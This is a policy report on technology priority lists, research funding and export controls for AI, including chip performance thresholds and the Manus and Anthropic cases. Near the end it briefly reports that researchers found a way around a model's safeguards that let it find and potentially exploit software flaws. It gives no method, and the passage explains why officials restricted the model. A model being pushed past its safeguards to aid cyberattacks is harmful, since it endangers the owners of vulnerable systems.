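Since 16 October, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies, including those already under way. This requirement applies until the revised catalogue takes effect. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) ("Announcement No. 48 of 2026") covers sales of ownership, licences for use abroad, and cases in which the owner or controller of a domestic technology becomes a foreign entity. The last case closely resembles the sale of the AI company Manus.

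### Manus

Manus is an AI agent that browses the internet, writes reports and carries out other tasks. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, began in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In summer 2025 it turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta, the American owner of Facebook, bought Manus that December. Reports of the price range from $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

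In January 2026 MOFCOM said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on technology exports, export controls and overseas investment, so the catalogue was one possible ground for blocking it. But the decision that spring came from the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, as PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* records. The office, part of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it.

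The office works under rules issued in December 2020. These cover direct and indirect foreign investment in China, including deals that give a foreign investor control of important information technology or internet services. If the parties have completed a prohibited deal, they must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier situation. The case was legally difficult because Meta had bought a Singapore company. Officials presumably regarded the purchase as an indirect investment in a business with Chinese origins, but they did not publish detailed reasoning. Other founders who have moved abroad therefore cannot tell which links to China bring them under review.

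Meta complied, and by June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee (2026) in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*. In August Manus told some users to back up their files, because it would delete data they had created since the purchase. The founders were running the company again by September. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reported that Manus's future ownership was unsettled and that Tencent, a Chinese technology group, might become the largest shareholder.

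PolicyCN inferred from the case that Beijing now regards AI agents as strategically sensitive. The October draft partly supports this because it has entries for agents. But the proposed ban covers agents for defence, critical infrastructure and core government work, not general-purpose assistants like Manus. Investment review would probably remain the stronger tool against a similar sale, because officials can use it without showing that a technology is in the catalogue.

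### Where Chinese documents place AI safety

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In an official text that promotes AI *anquan*, the word may refer to preventing a model from misbehaving, protecting it from hackers or protecting the state from misuse of the model. Readers can tell which only from context, and the word often covers all three.

In its planning documents, the Chinese government has mostly treated safety as a condition for developing AI rather than a field to develop. The State Council's 2017 AI plan, translated in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), lists a system for supervising and evaluating AI safety among its supporting measures, alongside laws and ethical norms. Safety does not appear in the AI entry of the 14th Five-Year Plan or in the research topics that AI News reports from the 15th. The American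 list, by contrast, now has a subfield for interpretability and control.

The AI Plus policy follows the same pattern and lists safety last among its eight supporting foundations, after foundations such as models, data and computing power. The State Council names opaque models, false outputs and algorithmic discrimination as risks, and wants systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In its October 2025 proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, the Party asked for better AI governance through laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical principles. It separately listed AI among the emerging fields in which China should strengthen its national security capability.

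Regulators give safety a more central place. PolicyCN describes a policy on AI agents from the internet regulator and other bodies, with safety and controllability as one of its principles. The State Council's 2026 legislative programme also calls for faster work on AI laws. MOFCOM gave AI safety as its first reason for the October draft. It said that non-state actors or malicious organisations could use AI-generated malicious code against critical infrastructure, and that AI must stay under human control.

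These texts support the view that the Chinese government treats AI safety chiefly as a matter to regulate, but they do not show that it neglects safety research. A national standards committee has published an AI safety governance framework that pairs risks with technical countermeasures, and one aim of the AI Plus policy is to strengthen the safety capabilities of models and algorithms. Safety researchers therefore have official support for their work, although the list of frontier technologies does not name AI safety.

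The export rules may affect AI safety and security research more directly than the plans do. The catalogue already restricts technology for finding software vulnerabilities and detecting sophisticated cyberattacks, and defenders need both. Under the draft, a foreign institute could still test a leading Chinese model over the internet, because online access is not an export. Interpretability research usually requires the model's weights, and sending unpublished weights to a foreign laboratory would need a licence. That licence might be automatic if the two sides were doing joint research with foreign resources.

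## How the lists affect research funding and research security

Unlike the list for Japan's K Program, the American, European and British priority lists do not come with their own budgets. Officials have to secure grants for listed technologies through the ordinary budget process, and the people who write the lists control only the beginning of that process.

### From a listed technology to a grant

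In the United States, the directors of OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) send agencies an annual memo on research priorities. Agencies use it when they draft their budget requests to OMB. OMB combines these into the president's budget request, which is due in early February but sometimes arrives late, according to the Computing Research Association's *Biden Administration Releases R&D Priorities Memo for Next Year's Budget Request* (2023). Congress then decides how much each agency gets, and the agency makes a spending plan, publishes calls for proposals and chooses among the applications.

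In 2026, the memo came out before the CET list that one would expect it to apply. Agencies received the memo, with their budget instructions for fiscal year 2028, on 21 July, but the list, with its new subfields, was not published until August. The White House described the strategy that contains the list as consistent with the memo, so officials presumably worked on both at once.

The memo can also come too late to have much effect. The lobbying firm Lewis-Burke Associates wrote in *Biden Administration Announces FY 2025 Research and Development Priorities* (2023) that the memo for fiscal year 2025, dated 17 August 2023, might have less effect than usual because agencies were already far along with their drafts. The memo for fiscal year 2027 came out more than a month later in the year, on 23 September 2025.

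Even without delays, a subfield that first appeared in August 2026, such as the authentication of AI agents, cannot influence an annual budget before the one for fiscal year 2028, which begins about 14 months later, on 1 October 2027. Applicants may then wait several more months for the first awards. Agencies can redirect existing money sooner, but the wait is long for a list whose last two editions were only two and a half years apart.

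### AI in the research priorities memos

The Biden administration put AI at the top of its priorities for fiscal year 2025. Young and Prabhakar (2023), in *Multi-Agency Research and Development Priorities for the FY 2025 Budget*, asked agencies to advance "trustworthy" AI "that protects people's rights and safety". They wanted to fund tools to help design regulation, trials of AI in public services, and "trustworthy, powerful advanced AI systems". They named no technical methods, so researchers in almost any branch of AI could claim that their work qualified. Their examples of critical and emerging technologies included microelectronics and quantum information science but not AI, which had a separate entry where they asked agencies to address its effects on national security.

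Two years later, the Trump administration was much more specific about AI research. Vought and Kratsios (2025), in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, made critical and emerging technologies the first of five priorities and listed AI first among them. They called for fundamental research into "novel AI paradigms and computing architectures", and emphasised systems that learn from less data, "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems", and protection against attack. They also prioritised better methods of evaluating AI and applications ranging from scientific discovery to drones.

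The memo for fiscal year 2028, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), treats AI mainly as a way of doing other science. Its AI section is built around the Genesis Mission, a programme that the president launched in November 2025 to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The mission is meant to avoid "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant". Agencies should instead fund AI as "a new instrument of scientific discovery". That includes foundation models for particular sciences, large scientific datasets, and automated laboratories in which AI systems propose experiments, run them and interpret the results.

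Kratsios and Vought did not repeat the 2025 passage on interpretability, control and robustness in their memo. Their priorities for basic computer science include algorithms, cryptography and the foundations of data science, but not machine learning. The CET list issued a month later has a subfield for all foundation models, while the memo promotes only those built for science. A university group that wants to train a better general-purpose language model is therefore working on a critical technology but gets little support from the budget guidance.

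There is a good economic argument for this approach, because companies already spend heavily on large models and a smaller federal grant for the same work would probably add little. But heavy private investment in a subfield does not mean that companies study every question in it. Kratsios and Vought did not say how much counts as "abundant", and they told agencies to favour work that industry is "unlikely to pursue on its own". An applicant in a well-funded subfield could cite that instruction to argue for a grant.

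The National Science Foundation (NSF) had begun moving in this direction a year earlier. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, part of its budget request for fiscal year 2026, lists AI spending by directorate (main division). Compared with the 2024 plan, the request cut AI funding for computer science from $342 million to $285 million. It raised AI funding for biology from $20 million to $50 million, for the geosciences from $2 million to $24 million, and for mathematics and the physical sciences from $73 million to $90 million. Total AI funding rose by only 3%, so most of the increase for the other sciences came from the cut to computer science.

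All three memos leave agencies considerable freedom. Young and Prabhakar required an addendum to each budget submission explaining how it addressed the priorities, but told agencies to stay within spending levels OMB had already set. Kratsios and Vought asked agencies to consider the 2028 priorities "as appropriate". They set a 90-day deadline for action plans from agencies with at least $3 billion in research funding, but those plans cover how agencies award funding, such as through prizes and longer grants, not which technologies they support.

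### What presidents requested and Congress enacted

Congress often disregards the president's research budget. For fiscal year 2026, the administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by 57%, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The administration still prioritized AI, quantum information science and the foundation's technology directorate, as the Congressional Research Service reports in *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress gave the foundation $8.75 billion, 124% more than the request, according to the service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*.

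Legislators also limited how far NSF could shift money between fields. They told it to spread its research money equitably and not to cut any directorate by more than 5% from its 2024 level, according to the Consortium of Social Science Associations' *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). NSF could not, for example, close much of its social science to pay for AI, though a directorate could still spend more of its own money on AI.

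The request for fiscal year 2027 is again far below what Congress has been providing. The table's figures for the three technologies come from NSF, and those for the directorate and the 2025 total come from the Council of Graduate Schools' *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026).

| NSF funding, in millions of dollars | Fiscal year 2025 | Requested for 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 965 | 655 | −32% |
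| Quantum information science | 365 | 231 | −37% |
| Advanced materials and manufacturing | 579 | 176 | −70% |
| Technology directorate | 618 | 350 | −43% |
| Whole foundation | 8,826 | 3,963 | −55% |

AI would receive about a third less money from NSF but a larger share of the foundation's total, 16.5% instead of 10.9%. The request for AI is $655.23 million, the same amount requested the year before. Being on the CET list does not explain why AI would fare better than the foundation as a whole, because advanced materials and manufacturing are also on the list and would lose 70%. NSF calls AI and quantum information science "Frontier Initiatives", its highest strategic priority, and being on that much shorter list seems to matter more.

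Congress has not passed a full budget for 2027. The fiscal year began on 1 October under a stopgap law that runs until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Under such a law, agencies generally continue at the previous year's rate and cannot start new programmes. In November senators, unlike the House, proposed a modest increase for NSF (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). The priorities that Vought and Kratsios set in September 2025 have therefore gone more than 14 months without a full-year budget to fund them.

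The stopgap law also paused a change that would have given political appointees control over science grants (Kovac, 2026, *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*). If it goes ahead, the change would probably give the administration's priorities more weight, and scientific reviewers' judgement less, in the choice of individual projects.

### The CHIPS Act focus areas

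The CHIPS and Science Act ties a technology list to funding more directly. NSF's Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP) uses the Act's ten key technology focus areas to guide its investments. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *Congress Should Fully Fund NSF's TIP Directorate to Make America More Competitive* (2025) that the directorate can fund only research in those areas and requires industry support for every project. However, the U.S. Code lets NSF's director make "limited investments" in other technologies.

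The director must review the focus areas every year in consultation with the heads of national intelligence and the FBI. In June 2025 the foundation asked the public whether to change them (Federal Register, 2025).

The directorate has never had the money that the Act envisaged. Ambrose reported that Congress recommended $16.3 billion over five years, an average of about $3.3 billion a year. The $618 million for 2025 was less than a fifth of that. NSF decided that all ten areas were still critical but that it could not afford to make a significant difference in all of them. According to Barfield's *The National Science Foundation* (2024), it narrowed its focus in 2024 to AI, biotechnology, advanced communications and data storage for the next three years. Quantum technology, robotics and semiconductors remained on the law's list but were no longer priorities for the directorate.

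In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Widder (2026) sees this as part of a twenty-year pattern in which Congress gave the foundation new duties without the money to carry them out. Widder, a longtime advocate for the agency, adds that the appropriations committees still defended it while its standing in the executive branch collapsed.

AI remained one of the four, but the directorate pays for only a small part of the foundation's AI research. Of the $655 million requested for AI in 2026, it accounted for $72 million, or 11%, the same dollar amount as in 2024. The computer science directorate, whose funding the focus areas do not restrict, had almost four times as much.

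The technology directorate's emphasis on commercial use also fits poorly with the latest memo, in which Kratsios and Vought ask agencies to raise the share of basic research and to justify any large expansion of later-stage development. The directorate exists largely to move discoveries towards market, so it may have to argue that companies would not do this work themselves.

### European and British funding

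The EU defines critical technologies separately for funding. The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform (STEP), which EU legislators created in February 2024, directs money from 11 existing EU programmes towards critical technologies. It covers three broad sectors: digital technologies and deep-tech innovation, clean technologies, and biotechnologies. A technology in one of these sectors counts as critical if it brings something innovative and cutting-edge, with significant economic potential, to the EU market, or if it reduces the EU's dependence on others.

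AI belongs to the digital sector, but its place on the 2023 list does not by itself qualify a project. A company building a European alternative to an American language model could argue that it meets both tests, while a shop installing an ordinary chatbot would struggle to meet either. The European Commission wanted €10 billion of new money for STEP, but member states agreed to €1.5 billion, all for defence research.

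In July 2025 the Commission proposed a much larger European Competitiveness Fund for the EU budget from 2028 to 2034. It organised the fund into four policy areas, with AI mainly under "digital leadership". The Commission again based these areas on sectors of the economy instead of reusing its ten critical technology areas.

The British government also set no common budget for its five critical technologies. Its 2023 framework came with £250 million for three of them: AI, quantum technologies and engineering biology. Separate strategies that year promised ten-year funding of £2.5 billion for quantum technologies, £2 billion for engineering biology and up to £1 billion for semiconductors. Another promised up to £100 million for research on future telecommunications. These sums cover different periods and probably include some older commitments, so they do not show which technology mattered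 most to ministers.

Much of the AI money was for computing. In March 2023 the Conservative government announced about £900 million for a supercomputer and a national computing service for AI researchers. In August 2024 Labour ministers shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including the supercomputer. In June 2025 they promised up to £750 million for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh. AI was one of the five critical technologies throughout, but this did not prevent its largest project from being shelved.

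### Research security

Researchers working on a listed technology can also face extra checks. Research security means protecting publicly funded research from theft or misuse by foreign governments. The main American policy dates from President Trump's first term and requires people with significant influence over federally funded research to disclose foreign jobs, foreign funding and other information that could reveal conflicts of interest.

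In the 2026 strategy, the White House also proposed that agencies not fund basic research by "high-risk entities", including companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Agencies would develop automated vetting of research proposals and, where appropriate, monitor projects after funding them. These measures mostly concern who does the research and who pays for it, so they could apply to a historian as well as an AI researcher.

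Officials use technology lists to decide which fields need closer attention. The White House recommends security measures designed for particular fields and gives the example of an FBI-led team that protects quantum research, but it does not mention a similar team for AI. Under its TRUST framework, announced in 2024, NSF planned to review quantum proposals for national security risks first and then extend the reviews to other technologies in the CHIPS Act. A university considering whether to host a visiting scientist might first check whether the project falls in a listed subfield and, if it does, look more closely at the visitor's employer and funders.

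Since May 2024, Canada's federal research councils have refused applications that would advance a listed sensitive technology, such as AI, if any of the researchers is currently affiliated with, or supported by, one of about 100 listed foreign institutions. The rule applies only when both the technology and the institution are listed, so most work with foreign partners can continue.

Such reviews would be harder to run for AI than for quantum technology because many more researchers use AI. NSF says it evaluated about 38,000 proposals from universities and colleges in fiscal year 2025. If AI's share of proposals matched its 10.9% share of the budget, officials would have more than 4,000 AI proposals to check each year. Many would come from biologists or engineers who use standard AI software and have nothing sensitive to steal. Officials could set these aside more easily if the list named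 precise subfields instead of having a single entry for "artificial intelligence."

The White House wrote that American research "remains open and is more secure" because of the existing policy, but gave no figures for delays, rejected partners or abandoned collaborations. It plans common disclosure forms and a shared store of information so that agencies do not collect the same details repeatedly, which suggests that the paperwork has become a burden. NSF is funding a programme of research on research security, which may eventually show whether the checks prevent enough theft to justify losing the collaborations they discourage.

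### Does listing move money?

Measuring the effect of listing would require comparing funding for a newly listed subfield with funding for a similar unlisted one, before and after the list came out. American budget records make this difficult. The government reports AI research in an annual supplement from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, but the supplement uses its own categories rather than the CET subfields. NSF also warns that its AI total may overlap with other topics. To find out whether foundation models received more money after joining the list in 2024, researchers would have to classify individual grants.

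The available records mostly suggest that the list follows existing funding priorities. NSF began its national AI research institutes in fiscal year 2019, before the first CET list came out in October 2020. The subfield "interpretability and control" has a similar history. The AI Action Plan called for breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness in July 2025, and Vought and Kratsios used similar terms that September. NSF's budget request for 2027 then replaced the previous year's "explainability and robustness" with "interpretability, control and robustness". "Interpretability and control" reached the CET list only in August 2026.

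Some projects also receive money without closely matching any subfield. The CET list's AI entry has never included openness, but NSF contributed $75 million to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI to build open AI infrastructure for science. The chipmaker Nvidia added $77 million.

The strongest sign of movement in the other direction is the foundation's AI spending, which rose 52%, from $636 million in its 2024 plan to $965 million in its 2025 plan, even though Congress did not increase the foundation's total budget that year. The White House had published a longer AI entry in February 2024, so the timing is consistent with the list influencing the spending. But AI had been on every edition of the list since 2020, and in the same period chatbots became widespread and a new president made AI a priority. The foundation did not explain the increase, and part of it may come from counting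 more existing work as AI.

This last possibility, that researchers and agencies relabel what they already do, is a common complaint about priority lists. NSF funded about 20% of the university proposals it evaluated in 2025, so a link to a favoured technology could decide whether a project gets funded. A chemist who adds a machine-learning step to an existing project can truthfully describe it as AI research. Officials seem to expect this, because Kratsios and Vought told agencies to avoid projects that use AI "without clear justification for why the problem requires AI-specific methods". Reviewers may find that test hard to apply, since nearly every field now has some plausible use for AI.

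Listing a technology probably has more influence on smaller decisions. In its 2026 strategy, the White House asked agencies to direct more scholarships and fellowships to listed technologies and to develop faster ways of funding them. A student choosing a subject may respond to a fellowship more readily than an established laboratory would change its programme. Those effects would take years to appear, and the list will probably have changed by then.

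## How listed AI technologies become export controls

Putting a technology on the CET list does not restrict its export. A company may export anything in the list's 12 AI subfields unless a separate rule restricts it. In its 2026 strategy, the White House discusses export controls in a different part from the list. It promises to update controls as technologies change and to drop outdated ones, but does not ask anyone to write controls for the subfields.

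The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on dual-use exports, which include the Commerce Control List. In 2018 Congress gave BIS a procedure for controlling new technologies, but BIS has rarely used it for AI. It adopted its most important AI controls, which restrict computer chips, under its general powers.

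### Section 1758

The procedure is set out in section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, which grew out of a dispute over foreign investment. Some legislators had wanted CFIUS to review overseas joint ventures in which American companies share technology. Congress left these to export officials and told them to look for "emerging and foundational technologies" that the existing lists had missed. BIS already had a process for controlling unlisted items that gave the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. The law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* says that section 1758 essentially wrote this process into law and made it a priority.

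Under the U.S. Code, a technology qualifies if it is essential to national security and is not already a critical technology for CFIUS under another list. Several agencies choose the technologies together. They must consider how far other countries have developed each one, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. They must also notify the public and invite comments. The Commerce Department must then require a licence at least for exports to countries under a U.S. embargo, including arms embargoes like the one on China.

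Congress also limited this power. Commerce does not have to require licences for ordinary sales of finished products or for companies' contributions to technical standards. The State Department must propose each new control to the international groups that coordinate export controls. If a group has not adopted it within three years, officials decide whether security concerns justify keeping the control without the group.

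The test is vaguer than the 1979 Act's, which was whether an export would significantly advance an adversary's military system. Congress did not say what makes a technology "essential". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies* notes that it also did not define "emerging" or "foundational", or explain how to tell them apart. BIS's Emerging Technology Division now assesses each candidate's maturity, supply chain and availability abroad, as well as American leadership in the technology.

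At the end of the process, BIS gives the technology an Export Control Classification Number on the Commerce Control List. The first digit is a broad category, such as 3 for electronics or 4 for computers. The letter gives the type of item: A for equipment, D for software and E for technology, which means the information needed to develop, produce or use something. The entry 3A090 covers certain chips, while 4E091, which BIS created for model weights, came under computer technology. An exporter finds the number that fits its product and checks whether the destination requires a licence. If it does and no exception applies, the exporter applies to BIS for a licence. For sensitive exports, BIS may apply a "presumption of denial", meaning it will normally refuse.

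### The 2018 notice

BIS began the process on 19 November 2018 by publishing 14 fields that it might control and asking how to define the emerging technologies within them. AI and machine learning was one field. BIS divided it into 11 subfields, which fall into five groups:

- learning methods: deep learning and other neural networks, reinforcement learning, and genetic algorithms, which improve a program by imitating evolution
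- decision-making: planning, and expert systems, which apply rules drawn from human specialists
- perception and language: computer vision, language processing, and the analysis of speech and other sounds
- fabricated media: tools that alter recordings or video, such as voice cloning
- infrastructure: AI chipsets and AI cloud services

The notice named more parts of AI than any edition of the CET list before 2026. The notice's categories largely matched those in an earlier Pentagon study of China, according to Crowell & Moring's *Identifying and Defining Emerging Technologies Subject to Control for Export* (2018). That study, by a Defense Department office in Silicon Valley, dealt mainly with Chinese investment in American start-ups, so its categories were not designed for deciding which exports to license.

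At the time, most of these technologies could be exported almost freely. Clifford Chance's *Commerce Department Request for Comments Forecasts Increased National Security Controls* (2018) explained that existing rules mainly restricted sales to a few sanctioned countries and to certain users and uses. Requiring a licence for all "computer vision" would have been a major change, since the term covers photo-sorting software as well as missile guidance. It could also have affected work inside the United States, where releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A company might have needed a licence before letting some of its foreign engineers work on its neural networks.

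BIS seems to have expected this problem. Mondaq's *Commerce Starts to Identify and Control Emerging Technologies* reports that the agency asked how controls would affect American technological leadership, and whether a technology should reach a certain stage of development before controls applied. Industry groups answered that broad controls would do more harm than good. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation predicted that other countries would copy the restrictions and shut American companies out of their markets, according to Digital Watch's *The US government is considering controls on exports of emerging technologies*.

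BIS did not create a control for each of the 11 subfields. In 2019 it restricted post-quantum cryptography and a few other items that other countries had already agreed to control. In August 2020 it asked for comments on foundational technologies. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, later criticised the Commerce Department for not yet carrying out the 2018 law, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place* reported.

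Castro's prediction was partly right. China restricted exports of some AI technologies in 2020 and proposed restricting many more in October 2026, though for its own reasons.

### The control on geospatial software

The one AI program that BIS did control, in January 2020, was a very specific kind of image-recognition software. It put software "specially designed" to automate the analysis of satellite images and similar data under the number 0D521. A program fell under the control only if it did four things:

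1. It gave the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, as positive and negative examples.
2. It adjusted the positive examples to a common scale, colour and rotation.
3. It used the examples to train a deep convolutional neural network, a kind of network suited to images, to detect the object.
4. It found the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern.

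Exporters needed a licence to send the controlled software to any destination except Canada. A military analyst could use the software to teach a computer to find a particular type of missile launcher without writing code. The control did not cover software that performed only the first three listed functions, or general-purpose tools for training image detectors.

BIS put this control in a holding category, where entries expire after one year unless BIS renews them. This gives officials time to propose a permanent control to other countries. BIS renewed this entry but did not follow it with similar controls on other AI software. An entry this narrow is easy to apply, but officials would need hundreds to cover the military uses of computer vision alone. Many would soon be out of date. Since BIS wrote this one, developers have moved to other kinds of network for much of this work.

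### From subfields to chip speeds

In October 2022 BIS took a different approach and restricted the chips that developers use to train large AI models. Chips are much easier to control than algorithms. Researchers publish most basic methods, and export rules generally do not cover published information. Only a few companies design the fastest chips, and almost all of them depend on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Chips also have measurable speeds, so an exporter can tell from the specifications whether it needs a licence, without deciding what counts as "deep learning".

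The 2022 rule applied to chips that were both fast at calculation and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded with the H800 for its Chinese customers. It calculated as fast as the company's best chip, the H100, but had slower connections, so it was legal to sell. A year later, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials dropped the test of connection speed and relied on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

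TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of the work in a neural network. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. A chip can usually perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so including the bit length keeps the score about the same whichever precision the maker quotes.

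For the H100 and the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, the calculation at 16 bits is:

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply-accumulate operations per second | 495 trillion | 74 trillion |
| Calculation | 2 × 495 × 16 | 2 × 74 × 16 |
| TPP | About 15,800 | About 2,370 |
| Share of the main threshold of 4,800 | 330% | 49% |

Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, which apply when the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. The TPP formula does not include this speedup.

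A chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 needs a licence for export to China. BIS also set lower TPP thresholds for chips with high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that buyers could not get around the rule by combining many small, efficient chips. These covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20, which has a density of about 2.9, missed the first of these lower thresholds by about 30 points of TPP and the second by about 0.3 points of density, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

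Precise thresholds make a rule easy to follow but also easy to design around. In April 2025 the US government closed this loophole without changing the formula, by telling Nvidia that its H20 chip needed a licence because of its fast memory and connections. Total processing performance (TPP) does not measure memory speed, which matters a great deal when a model is answering users' questions because the chip must repeatedly read the weights from memory. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and related commitments. The government began granting licences for the chip that August.

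### The chip rules in force in late 2026

In January 2026, the Trump administration relaxed the rules for sales to China through BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS previously presumed it would deny licences for advanced chips, but it now decides case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Among the chips below these limits, BIS named Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, and AMD's MI325X, whose TPP of about 20,900 is just under the limit. Nvidia's next generation of chips is well above the TPP limit.

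The exporter must certify that the sale will not make American customers wait longer, and that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users in China and several other countries. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year. It issued the rule under its general powers rather than section 1758, and without asking for comments first, as the Act allows.

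The January rule did not cover Chinese companies that rented chips abroad. A company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia processor could still rent time on one (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole*, 2026). In May BIS (2026) confirmed that chips destined for a Chinese company needed a licence even if the company was based outside China, but this did not stop a foreign data centre from buying chips and renting them to Chinese companies.

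A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote access to advanced chips. An exporter needs a licence to send these chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, at one site or across several that operate as a unified whole.

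That is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At half speed, they would perform about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 100 days and take more than eight years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to adapt an existing model or run a modest service, but not enough to train one of the largest models. It could rent 760 chips from each of several unconnected data centres, but training one model across sites with slow links between them is technically difficult.

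The following table summarises the main American rules:

| Export | Treatment in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200-class chips from the United States to China | Licence, decided case by case under the January conditions |
| Faster chips to China | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips to a Chinese company's operations in other countries | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips to a data centre that rents more than the TPP limit to Chinese companies | Licence |
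| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Licence, unless the user has American headquarters and the exporter reports the deal |
| Model weights | No entry of their own |

Morrison Foerster reports that BIS added the five countries because of the risk that chips would be diverted. The November rule also continues the licence requirement for dozens of other countries. Shipments already on their way have about a month to arrive, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit must get a licence within 90 days.

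Under the rule, BIS still regulates the export of the chips, but takes into account who will use them. It does not treat remote access to the chips as an export, although some news reports described it that way. Whether BIS may treat access to a computer or a model as an export is disputed, and the question had already arisen over Anthropic's models.

### The rule on model weights

BIS had tried to control models directly in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created a worldwide licensing system for chips and added the weights of closed-weight models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to the Commerce Control List as entry 4E091. BIS would presume denial of licences to export these weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial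 Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS extended the control to some models trained abroad. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, it also told cloud providers to treat requests from certain foreign companies for help training a model of this size as a warning sign.

In its official summary, BIS limited the control to "advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Open-weight models were exempt, in line with the general rule that the regulations do not cover published information. BIS also did not intend to control closed models less capable than the best open ones, since restricting them would achieve little. A developer could therefore avoid the ordinary licence by publishing its weights, a gap also present in China's October 2026 draft.

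The compute threshold avoided the difficulties of the 2018 subfields because officials did not have to define "foundation model". However, it was only a rough guide to what a model could do.

The control on model weights never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw and replace it. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reported that officials had told enforcement staff not to apply the rule. The text stayed in the regulations, and the law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to judge the risk of ignoring it for themselves. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's auditors whether a press release that suspended a regulation was itself a rule that Congress could review.

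BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The November 2026 rule deleted entry 4E091.

### The letter to Anthropic

The closest the government has come to a section 1758 control on advanced AI is a letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent on 12 June 2026 to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He told the company that it needed a licence to export its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or to give any foreign national access to them, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

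AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find and potentially exploit software flaws. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted organisations, and at the end of the month the government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only for American organisations that the government had approved.

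The letter relied partly on a provision of section 1758 that allows "interim controls", such as informing a particular company that it needs a licence. This method is fast and can target two named products, but it avoids the public debate that Congress built into the section. The provision applies to technologies that agencies have identified through the process described earlier, which must include notice and comment. A court might therefore ask when agencies had completed that process for Anthropic's models.

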